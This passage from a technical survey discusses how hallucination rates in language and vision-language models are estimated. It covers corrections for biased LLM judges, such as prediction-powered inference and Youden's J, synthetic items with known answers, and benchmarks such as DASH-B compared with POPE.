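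Prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample that resembles the full set. Suppose researchers deliberately fill the audit with difficult answers, so that half of them are hallucinated. The judge from the example would mark 47.5% of these answers as hallucinated and people would mark 50%, so the formula would add 2.5 points and raise the estimate from 30% to 32.5%. The true rate is 26.7%, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The sensitivity-specificity formula still gives the right answer if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations.

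That condition often fails when researchers compare models. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 20% of answers, but the second writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.90 on the first model's answers to 0.80 on the second's. The judge marks 25% of the first model's answers and 33% of the second's as hallucinated. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 20% and 30.7%, so a false gap of 8 points grows to almost 11.

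*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in a text-only test. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions, and Fiedler estimated how much more accurate Gemma was.

| Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
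| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When the correction used shared error rates, it made a wrong result more extreme, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the intervals were around 100 points wide. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly, but its estimate of the size was far off.

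The judges were too weak. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. On Gemma's answers, it was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between the models. On mathematics questions, J was higher and differed less, but the shared correction still found a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically level.

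If a judge's error rates depend on the kind of answer, researchers can also estimate them separately for each kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that does this. Each kind of answer then needs its own human labels, which brings back the problem of small samples.

None of these methods identifies which labels are wrong, so a corrected rate doesn't help anyone train or test a hallucination detector.

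### Items with known answers

Another approach is to decide what is true before making the item. A program can render a kitchen with a red kettle and then again with a blue one, so the correct colour is certain in both images. The program's object list can still differ from what is visible, for example if a large pot hides the kettle.

Even when the truth about an image is known, a model's reply to it still needs a label. Hong and colleagues made images in which the requested detail is missing or illegible, but had people label the replies because they thought keyword rules would miss too much. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses rules for the same kind of image, which made it practical to label 4,000 replies from each of nine models. People had to read replies by hand first. Some replies correctly quoted other text in the image,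 so the rules needed lists of permitted content to avoid counting them as hallucinations.

Tasks with a single correct output remove this difficulty. In the matrix multiplications that Amit and colleagues use, a program compares each number with the right one, so it marks −135 as wrong when the answer is 135. The program can also generate unlimited new problems, which models cannot have memorised. But a photograph of a kitchen has countless correct descriptions, so a program cannot grade them all by comparing them with a single right answer.

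To get labelled hallucinations in free text, researchers can insert errors into correct answers or have a model write false ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and that answers labelled correct may contain unnoticed natural hallucinations. Even when the labels are correct, the test can be too easy. The fine-tuned model scored almost perfectly on prompted hallucinations but below 0.7 on natural ones.

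Human-written errors don't reflect the habits of any particular model, and SHEEP's annotators agreed on them more often than on model outputs. But human writing also has a recognisable style. Mickus and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and letter sequences to identify who had written each answer. It recognised the human-written answers with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the language, and recognised Gemma 3's and Qwen3-VL's answers about as easily. Human-written answers also usually contain exactly one error, while model outputs often contain none and sometimes several.

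Mickus and colleagues suggest using answers with plain, deliberate mistakes as a sanity check. If a hallucination detector does well on model outputs but poorly on these answers, it has probably learned something other than hallucination.

DASH-B uses natural photographs and has people confirm the labels. Augustin and colleagues took images from their automatic search that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and kept only those where two people agreed that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images covering 70 objects, to which they added an equal number that do contain the object. The table shows how often other models correctly answered that an object was absent.

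| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |

PaliGemma2-3B is the best of the three on POPE and the worst on DASH-B. The harder images reveal differences that don't show up on POPE, but a 59% error rate on them does not mean that the model hallucinates in 59% of ordinary photographs, because every image was selected for causing errors in both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. The selection also makes some comparisons unfair, since those two models fail on every image by design, and a model that shares components with either of them may do worse than an equally good model that does not.

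Augustin and colleagues also trained PaliGemma on other images from the search. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but changed much less on other benchmarks. It rose from 93.2% to 95.4% on AMBER's questions about whether an object exists and from 79.9% to 80.2% on R-Bench. On POPE it fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, a drop small enough that POPE's label errors could account for it.
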